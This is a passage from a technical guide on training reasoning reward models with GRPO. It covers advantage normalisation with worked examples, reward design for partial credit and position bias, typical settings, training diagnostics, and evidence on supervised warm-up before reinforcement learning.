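where $\bar R$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The ratio $\rho_{i,k}$ compares a token's probability under the model being updated with its probability under the model that generated the samples.

Clipping limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model generated it. If the token's advantage is positive, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective any further. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 doesn't either. Because the formula takes a minimum, the limit applies only to changes in the direction the advantage favors, so a token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still gets a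 full correction.

The limit on the ratio matters only when developers make several updates from the same samples, because the ratio is exactly 1 on the first update and drifts away from 1 on later ones. Chen and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 comparisons for RM-R1 into eight smaller updates, so the limit can take effect from the second update onward.

Some developers raise only the upper limit. Otherwise, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, which is slow if it begins a useful line of reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the higher limit as a way to let the probability of rare but good tokens grow faster.

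The last term in the objective, weighted by $\beta$, is the same drift penalty as in RLHF. It discourages the model from moving away from a frozen copy, usually the reward model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty restrains the total change over the run, whereas clipping acts on the change made in each batch.

The factor $1/|o_i|$ gives each output the same total weight whatever its length. Each token in a wrong output of 2,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong output of 500, so training discourages long mistakes less strongly. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a popular set of changes to GRPO, instead averages over the tokens of all outputs together.

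Hong and colleagues write the Think-RM objective with a single ratio for the whole output, though this may be shorthand. If the objective does use a single ratio, clipping would be far more frequent, because small changes in token probabilities multiply. For example, if each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole output becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

### A worked example with eight samples

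Suppose the model judges one comparison eight times and is right six times. With rewards of 1 and 0,

$$\bar R=\frac68=0.75,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{6(0.25)^2+2(0.75)^2}{7}}\approx 0.463$$

$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{0.25}{0.463}\approx+0.54,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{-0.75}{0.463}\approx-1.62$$

The two wrong samples each get three times the weight of a right one, and the advantages sum to zero. This calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 7. Dividing by 8 instead changes only the scale, giving +0.58 and −1.73.

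RM-R1 uses rewards of +1 and −1. The mean is then 0.5, the distances from it are 0.5 and −1.5, and the standard deviation is 0.926. The distances and the standard deviation have both doubled, so the advantages are again +0.54 and −1.62. In general, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the advantages.

This casts doubt on a comparison by Whitehouse and colleagues, who report that J1 did slightly worse when they added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs about following instructions, but rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. If the change only replaced a reward of 0 with −1 and the normalisation was standard, the two reward schemes were equivalent. The differences would then come from random variation between training runs, and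 similar gaps between other designs would be weak evidence that one is better.

The number of right samples determines how the group's weight is distributed:

| Right samples out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Size of update relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 | 66% |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 | 100% |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 | 87% |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 | 66% |
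| 8 | 0 | – | 0% |

The last column follows from an identity that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of the $G$ samples are right, and if one sets aside clipping, the drift penalty and the division by length, the update from the group is

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar u_{+}-\bar u_{-}\big)$$

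where $\bar u_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability of the right outputs and $\bar u_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The difference in brackets gives the direction, and the factor before it is the standard deviation of the rewards. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, squares this factor. A group with seven right samples then has 44% of the weight of an even split, instead of 66%.

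### Unanimous groups

If all eight samples are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the eight traces, and the compute used to generate them is wasted.

If the model judges a comparison correctly with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ samples is unanimous is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight samples, this is under 1% for $p=0.5$, 10% for $p=0.75$ and 43% for $p=0.9$, so the waste grows as the reward model improves. With the five samples that Whitehouse and colleagues use, the chance is 59% for $p=0.9$. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous, using recorded success rates on about 216,000 maths problems.

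*DAPO* deals with this by discarding unanimous groups and sampling more comparisons until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful groups per update constant, but the discarded groups still use compute. Evidence on whether this is worthwhile is mixed and comes from tasks other than judging text. *DAPO* reports that training reached the same performance faster. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports no gain on the task itself. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to score image quality, found that 15.75% of groups had identical rewards. Skipping them improved two correlation measures by only 0.006 and 0.008 while adding about 40% to the training time, so the paper returned to ordinary GRPO. Removing easy comparisons before training, as Hu and colleagues did for CE-RM, serves the same purpose without repeated resampling, though comparisons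 can become easy later in the run.

In pairwise judging, when a comparison is far too hard for the model, it guesses, about half of its guesses match the label, and the group gets the largest update in the table. The right and wrong traces differ only by luck, so these updates should roughly cancel over time, but they add noise. Ordinary maths training mostly avoids this problem because when a question is far too hard, all the samples are wrong and the group has no effect.

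Wrong labels do more harm. Suppose the label is wrong and the model picks the better answer in seven of eight samples. The remaining sample matches the label and gets an advantage of +2.47, so the update most strongly reinforces the one trace in which the model chose the worse answer.

### Rewards that give partial credit

Many reward models output more than a choice between two answers, so their developers have to decide what counts as partly right. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained pointwise judges to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a 235-billion-parameter reward model that the company built to train a smaller language model.

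| Reward model | What it outputs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | A choice between two answers | +1 if right, −1 otherwise |
| Think-RM, binary | A choice between two answers | 1 if right, 0 otherwise |
| Think-RM, six-step | Direction and strength of preference | 1 if exact, 0.5 if only the direction is right, 0 otherwise |
| J1, pointwise | A score from 0 to 10 for one answer | 1 if the preferred answer scores higher than the other, 0 otherwise |
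| DeepSeek-GRM | A score from 1 to 10 for each answer | +1 if the best answer scores strictly highest, −1 otherwise |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | A score from 0 to 9 for one answer | 1 minus the squared error divided by 81; −1 if invalid |
| NVIDIA | Two helpfulness scores and a ranking | Minus the sum of the three errors; a further −10 for broken format |

DeepSeek-GRM's rule works for any number of answers and counts a tie for first place as wrong, but it does not depend on the order of the other answers. When there is only one answer, its score must match the reference score exactly.

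The effect of half credit in Think-RM depends on the other samples in the group. If six of eight samples get the direction right but not the strength and the other two are wrong, the rewards are 0.5 and 0, and the advantages are +0.54 and −1.62. Half credit then has the same effect as full credit. If six samples are exact and two get only the direction right, those two have an advantage of −1.62, the same as a wrong verdict in the binary example. The model therefore learns direction first and strength later. This order is sensible, but in a nearly perfect group a small error in strength gets as large a penalty as a wrong choice. Hong and colleagues' results do not show whether the finer scale helps, because the six-step model had fewer training comparisons than the binary one.

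NVIDIA's reward has no separate term for choosing the right answer. Suppose the labels give the first answer a helpfulness of 4, the second a helpfulness of 3, and the pair a ranking of 2, on a scale where 1 means the first is far better and 6 means the second is. A prediction of 5, 1 and 1 favours the correct answer but overstates how much better it is, with errors of 1, 2 and 1. A prediction of 3, 4 and 4 favours the wrong answer, with errors of 1, 1 and 2. The errors add up to 4 in both cases, so both predictions get a reward of −4. This suits a model that must give graded scores, but someone who mainly needs the right choice would want to penalise the second prediction more.

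The squared-error reward penalizes large errors most. If, of eight scores, three are exact, three are off by one, one is off by two and one is off by three, the advantages are +0.64 for the exact scores, +0.32 for those off by one, −0.64 for the one off by two and −2.25 for the one off by three. If an output with no valid score replaces the worst one, it gets a reward of −1, while the others still get at least 0.95. The advantages become +0.37, +0.35, +0.30 and −2.47, so the gap between an exact score and one that is off by two shrinks from 1.28 to 0.07.

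This may explain why Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reinforcement learning to better formatting. After the warm-up, 5% to 10% of their judges' outputs were malformed, for example because they never stopped or repeated themselves, and reinforcement learning cut this to under 1%. At the initial rates, between a third and just over half of all groups of eight would contain at least one malformed output, and in those groups the reward mostly trains the judge to format its output correctly. NVIDIA's penalty of 10 should have a similar effect whenever the errors in the scores are small. A milder penalty, or normalising the format and accuracy rewards separately, would preserve more of the signal about accuracy.

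### Why a bonus for agreeing in both orders can cancel

To reduce position bias, developers would like to reward a judge for reaching the same correct verdict whichever answer comes first. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tried such a bonus in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* and found that it had essentially no effect on training.

They sampled eight judgments of a story pair in one order and eight in the other, and normalised each set of eight as its own group. A right verdict earned 1. If the majority vote was right in both orders, every right verdict earned an extra 1. Within one group, then, either all the right verdicts get the bonus or none do. Let $a_i$ be 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be 2 if the comparison earned the bonus and 1 if it did not. The reward is $R_i=c\,a_i$, and its advantage is

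$$A_i=\frac{c\,a_i-c\,\bar a}{c\,s_a}=\frac{a_i-\bar a}{s_a}$$

where $\bar a$ and $s_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $a_i$. The factor $c$ disappears. In the worked example, rewards of 2 and 0 again give +0.54 and −1.62. A trace of the bonus survives only because implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The bonus does raise the average reward in the training logs, so a developer could easily believe that it was working.

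Several obvious fixes do not help. Normalising all sixteen samples together fails because every right verdict in the larger group still has the same $c$. Giving no reward unless both majorities are right is worse, because every sample in a group that fails this test gets zero reward, and the model learns nothing from the comparisons where order matters. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would preserve the bonus, but it would double the updates on comparisons that the model already tends to judge correctly in both orders, where updates are least needed.

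A better design matches individual samples. The developer pairs the first sample in one order with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on, and gives both members of a pair a reward of 1 only if both are right. Rewards now vary among the right verdicts within a group, so normalisation can't remove the effect. If the model is right with probability $p$ in one order and $q$ in the other, the expected reward is $pq$, and its gradient is

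$$\nabla(pq)=q\,\nabla p+p\,\nabla q$$

With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.3$, improvement in the weaker order gets three times the weight of improvement in the stronger one. But 70% of the right verdicts in the stronger order get no reward because the paired verdict is wrong, which adds noise. Alternatively, the developer can compute ordinary advantages and then weight them more heavily for comparisons on which the two orders disagree. Neither method helps with a judge that always picks the first answer, because such a judge never produces a pair of right verdicts or a group with mixed rewards.

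J1's reward for being right in both orders made its verdicts more consistent, though Whitehouse and colleagues do not specify how they match samples. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs whose labels come from checkable tasks, the 8-billion-parameter J1 changed its verdict with the order in 36.8% of pairs when trained on both orders without this reward. Adding the reward lowered that figure to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%. Without the reward, training on both orders made almost no difference on this benchmark compared with using one random order.

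The pointwise J1 gave tied scores to 9.4% of the same pairs and ranked 53.8% correctly. This figure is not directly comparable with the pairwise 43.9%, because random guessing gives different results in the two setups. A pairwise judge that guesses independently in each order is right in both orders 25% of the time, while a pointwise judge that assigns random scores ranks nearly half of the pairs correctly.

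### Typical settings

The published settings are fairly similar, except for the drift penalty:

| Recipe | Samples per comparison | Learning rate | Drift penalty $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 7 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| Think-RM | 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001 |
| J1, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 |
| J1, 70 billion parameters | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, later 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
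| Raychev and colleagues | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003 |

NVIDIA also uses eight samples. Chen and colleagues lower the learning rate for larger models, from 1 × 10⁻⁶ at 7 billion parameters to 5 × 10⁻⁷ at 32 billion.

Bay and Yearick calculate that eight samples are enough for comparisons that the model gets right about half the time, giving 93% of the average update that a very large group would. For comparisons that the model gets right 5% or 95% of the time, eight samples give only 54%.

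Researchers disagree on how much the drift penalty matters. Without it, the smaller J1 model's accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.4% to 69.8%, but its results on the other five benchmarks changed by less than a point. Liu, Yu and colleagues found no benefit from it. The DeepSeek-GRM team used a larger penalty than usual, in place of a format reward, to keep the output well formed and prevent severe biases.

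Reinforcement learning takes much more compute than the supervised warm-up. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran one pass of supervised fine-tuning in about 10 hours on 8 A100 GPUs. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning took about 20 hours on 32 A100s, which is eight times the GPU-hours. Their best models came after 100 to 200 steps.

### Warning signs during training

Average reward alone is a poor guide because it can rise when the format improves or when a bonus cancels. Verdict accuracy, tracked separately, is more informative, as are the share of outputs with no valid verdict, trace length and the share of unanimous groups.

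The share of invalid outputs should fall quickly and stay low. A separate format reward is often unnecessary after a warm-up. Chen and colleagues found that it made no significant difference, and Whitehouse and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement. If invalid outputs become more common, the length limit is one possible cause. Under RM-R1's rule, a trace that hits the limit before reaching a verdict gets the same reward as one with a wrong verdict, even if its reasoning was sound. *What Broke & Why* recommends against giving truncated outputs the full penalty.

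Trace length is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues' traces got shorter during reinforcement learning, from 2,267 to 1,423 tokens on RewardBench and from 3,229 to 1,799 on RM-Bench. Much of the removed text was probably redundant, because accuracy rose by about a point on RewardBench and held steady on RM-Bench. RM-R1's traces also shortened at first after the warm-up, then grew again while the reward kept rising. Growth is therefore not a fault in itself, but it is a bad sign when the extra text is repetitive and accuracy does not improve. When Whitehouse and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choice of tokens varied, J1's outputs became longer and more repetitive. Accuracy fell on all six benchmarks, including by six points on FollowBenchEval.

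A sudden fall in reward usually means that something has gone wrong in training. Chen and colleagues saw a sharp drop near the end of a run without a warm-up and suggested that overfitting might be the cause. Overfitting normally lowers accuracy on new data while the training reward stays high, so an unstable update seems at least as likely. Slow progress at the start is not a reason to stop training. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge whose static accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.5% in the first 100 steps, and from 71.5% to 79.2% between steps 200 and 250.

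Saving the model regularly lets the developer return to a version from before a collapse and choose the version that does best on held-out comparisons. Those comparisons should not come from a benchmark on which the developer also reports results. Whitehouse and colleagues chose among versions of J1 by their accuracy on RewardBench, so J1's published score on that benchmark is probably a little too high.

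## Whether to fine-tune on demonstrations before reinforcement learning

A developer can train a judge with supervised fine-tuning alone, or skip it and apply reinforcement learning to an ordinary language model. Most published recipes use both, but in very different proportions. Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 with 8,700 comparisons for supervised fine-tuning and about 64,000 for reinforcement learning, while *RightDiff* (2026) describes using 50,000 and 5,000. Few papers test whether a judge needs both stages.

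### Why developers use both stages

The simplest reason for a warm-up is to teach the model the output format. Reinforcement learning can reward a verdict only if a program can find it in the output, and some recipes need much more structure than that. Hu and colleagues, for example, use the warm-up to teach CE-RM to write criteria before scoring. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a judge that writes criteria for a second model, which takes them one at a time and decides which answer does better on each. Part of the reward depends on those decisions, so the judge has to write clearly separated criteria from the first step of reinforcement learning. Its warm-up teaches this format with 20,000 traces.

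Another reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already writes some of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that without demonstrations, weaker models often fail to come up with good criteria for judging chat, especially if they are small. A simplified model shows why a rare habit spreads slowly. Suppose a judge reasons carefully with probability $h$ and is then right with probability $a_1$. Otherwise it is right with probability $a_0$. Its accuracy is $a_0+h(a_1-a_0)$, and if a parameter $z$ controls the habit through $h=\sigma(z)$, then

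$$\frac{d(\text{accuracy})}{dz}=h(1-h)(a_1-a_0)$$

At $h=0.001$ this gradient is about 250 times smaller than at $h=0.5$, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples contain even one careful trace. Pairwise judging makes the problem worse because careless traces are usually right at least half the time, so $a_1-a_0$ can't be much more than 0.5. A warm-up raises $h$ before reinforcement learning begins.

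The last common reason to fine-tune first is stability. A model that already writes sensible judgments should need smaller changes during reinforcement learning, so training should be less likely to collapse.

The usual argument for continuing after the warm-up is that imitation overfits to the teacher's patterns. Chen and colleagues give a formal version. Suppose a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer, usually gives the same verdict as sound judgment, and let $d$ be the share of cases in which the two disagree. If the developer keeps a fraction $f$ of the traces and drops the rest as poor, then

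$$d_{\text{all}}=f\,d_{\text{kept}}+(1-f)\,d_{\text{dropped}}$$

If $f=0.75$ and disagreement occurs in 2% of the kept cases and 22% of the dropped ones, it occurs in 7% of all cases. Giving up the shortcut then improves accuracy by only 2 points on the fine-tuning data, but by 7 points in reinforcement learning on all the cases. The argument assumes that shortcuts fail more often in the dropped cases, which is plausible, but the paper does not test it. The argument also does not fit RM-R1 very well, which used o3 to correct most of the teacher's failures and kept the corrected cases in the warm-up.

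Hong and colleagues use reinforcement learning partly for a more practical reason, to remove redundant reasoning steps. The fine-tuned model copies these steps from the traces of its teacher, QwQ-32B, which had no special training as a judge.

### How much each stage adds

The table below gives the main results as percentages of correct verdicts, except in the two rows on agreement with gpt-oss-120b, which use a different measure.

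| Starting model and test | Untrained | Fine-tuning only | RL only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, RewardBench (RM-R1) | 85.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 (Think-RM) | 67.47 | 74.86 | – | 81.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer3 (Think-RM) | 65.29 | 71.48 | – | 73.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench (Think-RM) | 70.95 | 85.44 | – | 86.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RM-Bench (Think-RM) | 63.79 | 75.19 | – | 75.06 |
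| Qwen3 4B, agreement with gpt-oss-120b | – | – | 85.10 | 85.94 |
| Qwen3 8B, agreement with gpt-oss-120b | – | – | 85.99 | 89.34 |
| Qwen3 4B, creative writing | 60.0 | 64.7 | 83.2 | – |

Only the RM-R1 row is complete. Chen and colleagues conclude from their ablation that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but their numbers don't support this well. With the final prompt, reinforcement learning alone produced 5.0 of the 5.6 points gained, and the fine-tuning warm-up added the other 0.6. Improving the prompt added about twice as many points as the warm-up.

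The 0.6-point gain comes mainly from ordinary chat, one of the four categories that RewardBench averages. The warm-up raised accuracy there from 92.3% to 95.3%, a difference of about 11 of the 358 comparisons. Hard chat and safety improved by 0.5 and 0.3 points, and reasoning fell by 1.1. The untrained model had scored 95.8% on ordinary chat, so the warm-up mostly prevented a loss that RL-only training caused.

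The test may understate the value of a warm-up for two reasons. It used the largest RM-R1 model, while Chen and colleagues expect small models to need demonstrations most. It also relied on RewardBench, which does not separate these recipes well. A version that had the warm-up and then learned only to output the labelled verdict, with no reinforcement learning, scored 91.2% on RewardBench, almost the same as the full RM-R1. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 everyday scenarios, that version scored 65.4% and the full RM-R1 scored 73.0%. Chen and colleagues report no RL-only results on RMB or RM-Bench, where a benefit from the warm-up might be easier to see.

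They also compare two judgments of the sickle-cell answers. The RL-only model weighted relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30% and clarity at 30%. It left out accuracy and chose the answer that listed more symptoms. The model with the warm-up gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other answer. This is consistent with demonstrations teaching better criteria, but it is one example that the team selected.

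Reinforcement learning after the warm-up is easier to justify, although what it improves varies. For RM-R1, it raised accuracy by 2.4 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on RM-Bench and 1.0 on RMB. Some of these gains may come from the extra data, since the second stage used about 64,000 comparisons that the warm-up did not.

For Think-RM, the gain was 6.7 points on held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, the dataset it trained on. The gain was 1.8 points on HelpSteer3, which differs somewhat from HelpSteer2, and 0.9 on RewardBench. Accuracy on RM-Bench did not change, though the traces became more than 40% shorter. The gains were less regular for the version that predicts the strength of a preference, at 1.8 points on HelpSteer2, 3.5 on HelpSteer3, 1.3 on RewardBench and 0.4 on RM-Bench.

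These results fit poorly with the claim that reinforcement learning is there to help the judge generalise. During reinforcement learning, the binary model improved least on unfamiliar data, where it should have improved most if this stage were correcting overfitting to the teacher from the warm-up. Fine-tuning on QwQ-32B's traces had already raised RM-Bench accuracy by 11.4 points. Reinforcement learning mainly made the judge better at predicting the judgements of HelpSteer2's annotators and reduced the compute needed to run it. Hong and colleagues did not train an RL-only version, so we can't tell from their results whether Llama 3.1 8B needed the warm-up.

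### Whether a warm-up makes training more stable

When Chen and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 without a warm-up, its traces grew steadily, and the reward dropped late in the run. The reward rose smoothly throughout when they trained the same model with a warm-up.

This is the only direct evidence on stability among these studies, and it is weak because there was only one run of each kind and the two runs used different rewards. The RL-only run gave 1 point for correct format and another for a correct verdict, while the other run gave +1 or −1 for the verdict alone. As the RL-only traces got longer, more of them may have hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. Those outputs would have lost both points, which could produce a steep drop in reward even if the model had not become a worse judge.

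Other RL-only runs did not collapse. Raychev and colleagues measured their 4-billion-parameter judge every 50 steps, and its accuracy rose each time, reaching 82.3% after 300 steps. NVIDIA reports steady improvement for a much larger judge. Unlike Qwen2.5, the models both teams started from could already reason at length, so a warm-up may still help stabilize training for models that can't. Stability is also a weaker reason for a warm-up than a lasting improvement in accuracy would be, because a version saved before a late collapse can still be used.

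### Whether the teacher knows what the labels reward

Two studies of small Qwen3 judges seem to conflict on how much demonstrations help. Demonstrations noticeably improved the larger judge in one study, but helped little compared with reinforcement learning in the other. The most likely explanation is that the labels were related to the teacher differently in the two studies.

Liu, Yu and colleagues treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores were correct by definition. They took user instructions and answers from a public preference collection and had the model reason about each answer and score it from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. They first trained the small judges to imitate both the reasoning and the scores, usually over two or three passes through the data, and then trained them with GRPO. They trained the RL-only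 judges with GRPO alone.

The team measured agreement on 738 held-out examples with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

where $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the disagreement between two judges' scores and $D_{\text{expected}}$ is the disagreement one would expect by chance. The figures in the table are alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means identical scores and 0 means no better than chance.

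The warm-up raised agreement only from 85.10 to 85.94 for the 4-billion-parameter judge, but from 85.99 to 89.34 for the 8-billion-parameter judge, which removed about a quarter of the remaining disagreement. Chen and colleagues' argument about small models would predict a larger gain for the smaller judge. The smaller judge may have been less able to use the teacher's reasoning, but with two sizes and apparently one run of each, the difference could also be noise. Policies trained with the RL-only judges also received much lower scores from gpt-oss-120b, so the small gap in agreement may understate the warm-up's contribution.

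In the two-stage judges, reinforcement learning mainly fixed formatting, so most of the agreement with the teacher's scores evidently came from the supervised warm-up. But judges trained only with reinforcement learning came close to the same agreement without training on any of the teacher's reasoning. The two stages can teach much of the same thing, so the gain from adding reinforcement learning after the warm-up does not show what reinforcement learning could do alone.

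Raychev and colleagues had a different source of labels. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where the label was whichever story had more votes. This model wrote no reasoning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabelled about 22,000 other pairs, and the small judges learned from those labels. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, the team compared four options:

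- The untrained model, reasoning before its verdict, scored 60.0%.
- Self-teaching with the STaR method, in which the judge learned from its own successful traces, gave 60.7%.
- Fine-tuning on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B gave 64.7%.
- GRPO, with no demonstrated traces, gave 83.2%.

The self-taught result is consistent with the weakness of STaR's filter when there are only two options. Suppose a judge can tell which story is better in 20% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 60% of the time, but two-thirds of the traces that pass the filter will be lucky guesses. Fine-tuning on these guesses teaches the judge little that it did not already do.

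Fine-tuning a model on its own correct samples can also fail where the right answer is hard to guess. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares this method with GRPO on tasks other than judging. When the model always chose its most likely next token, one round of fine-tuning did not improve its accuracy. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%, but a control that trained only the format did better. GRPO reached 70.1% to 77.1% by making the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. It did not enlarge the set of problems the model could ever solve.

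The weak result for Qwen3-32B's traces probably has a different cause. The teacher could reason about stories but had not been trained to predict Reddit users' votes. The model that supplied the labels had learned to predict them, but it wrote no reasoning for the small judge to imitate. Raychev and colleagues do not report the teacher's accuracy, but their smaller untrained models were all far less accurate than the trained ones, so the teacher was probably well below 83% too. The 4-billion-parameter judge could also already reason at length, so it had little to learn about reasoning in general from the teacher's traces.

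Most of the results in the table can be explained by the fact that fine-tuning gives the model some of the teacher's abilities, whereas reinforcement learning trains it to agree with the labels. When gpt-oss-120b was the teacher, it also produced the labels, which is the best case for imitation. On RM-Bench, Think-RM gained a great deal from imitating a teacher that was much better at checking maths and code, and nothing from further training on HelpSteer2's labels. On HelpSteer2 itself, where the labels reflect the annotators' preferences, reinforcement learning added nearly as much as imitation.

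Raychev and colleagues did not try fine-tuning on the teacher's traces and then applying GRPO, so their results do not rule out a benefit from using both. The results do suggest a limit on how much time fine-tuning first could save. The RL-only judge reached 64.5% after 100 steps, about the same as the fine-tuned judge. If the fine-tuned judge had then improved at the same rate as the RL-only judge, fine-tuning first would have saved about 100 of the 300 steps, or 12,800 sampled traces. It could have saved less if it had made the judge's traces less varied.

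### Starting models that already reason

Many recent language models have already learned to write long reasoning, so they don't need fine-tuning on demonstrations to teach them that. NVIDIA started its reward model from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 "Thinking" model and trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO) without this step, relying on a penalty for broken format to keep outputs usable. Accuracy rose steadily on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and NVIDIA's own validation set. NVIDIA did not train a version with demonstrations first for comparison.

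In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used GRPO, without a warm-up, to train models to rank their own attempts at programming problems. They scored rankings with NDCG, a measure that gives more credit for placing correct programs near the top. When a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 "Thinking" model ranked programs written by its untrained version, this training raised the score from 70.1 to 73.7. The "Instruct" version of the same model, which does not reason at length by default, improved less, from 47.2 to 48.9. This fits the idea that RL-only training works better on a model that already reasons, though the Instruct model's gain is only slightly larger than the measurement error.

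Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They trained ordinary Qwen2.5 models, which had the warm-up, and versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek versions went straight to reinforcement learning on all the comparisons.

| Size | Starting model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
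| 7B | Ordinary, with warm-up | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| 7B | DeepSeek-distilled, RL only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| 14B | Ordinary, with warm-up | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| 14B | DeepSeek-distilled, RL only | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| 32B | Ordinary, with warm-up | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| 32B | DeepSeek-distilled, RL only | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

The DeepSeek-distilled models did better on RM-Bench at every size, mostly because of maths and code. At 32 billion parameters they scored 91.8% on its maths questions, against 80.2% for the ordinary version. They did worse on RMB at every size, and by 11 points at 7 billion parameters. General training in reasoning is therefore not a full replacement for demonstrations of judging, at least for small models and everyday requests. But training was not the only difference, since the DeepSeek-distilled models also used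 a shorter prompt that did not ask for criteria. DeepSeek had also already given them a warm-up, with about 90 times as many examples as RM-R1's.

The 8-billion-parameter judge of Liu, Yu and colleagues is a clearer sign that a model that already reasons can still benefit from demonstrations. Qwen3 has a built-in reasoning mode, yet agreement rose by 3.35 when the judge also learned from the gold standard's traces.

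*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) trained a customer-support agent, rather than a reward model, from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model. A judge found unsupported or rule-breaking statements in 9.4% of the agent's text answers after fine-tuning and GRPO, and in 8.6% after GRPO alone. The GRPO-only agent also answered more often, but its responses met the customer's need slightly less often (71.5% against 74.2%). The two agents may have had different rewards, so this is weak evidence that a capable starting model does not need fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

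### Whether a warm-up teaches form or content

If a warm-up mainly teaches format, developers could use far fewer demonstrations and worry less about their quality. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this on school maths problems with OLMo-2-1B, a small base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They inserted realistic mistakes into the demonstrations, such as a wrong operation or a missing step, and carried each mistake through the rest of the calculation. They tried 361 versions of the training data, with up to 100% of the examples corrupted.

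After fine-tuning alone, average accuracy fell from 43.6% with correct demonstrations to 13.8% when every demonstration was corrupted. These figures count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right. After GRPO, accuracy was about 60% at every level of corruption. A model's accuracy after fine-tuning had almost no correlation with its accuracy after GRPO.

The team then replaced the demonstrations with minimal examples that showed only the layout, such as a one-line sum between the reasoning markers, followed by an answer. GRPO reached 35.00% without a warm-up, 60.71% after a warm-up on correct, full-length demonstrations, and 69.30% after a warm-up on eight minimal examples, all containing wrong sums.

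The last figure probably overstates the advantage of minimal examples. Eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.93%, and there is no obvious reason why examples with wrong arithmetic should lead to a score eight points higher, so the results may vary a lot between runs. The scoring also exaggerates the harm from skipping the warm-up, because it counted an answer only if the model put it after an exact marker. With 32 attempts per problem, the GRPO-only model solved 80.1%, and none of the warm-ups raised that by as much as 10 points. Still, a few examples of the layout were clearly enough to make reinforcement learning work much better for this model.

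Most reward models start from models that already follow instructions, so a prompt can often specify the format without any demonstrations. Corrupted demonstrations could also do more lasting damage to a judge than to a maths model, because reinforcement learning has more difficulty removing a judge's bad reasoning. A maths model that copies a wrong method nearly always gets a wrong answer and no reward, while a judge that copies a bad method still gets the reward about half the time.

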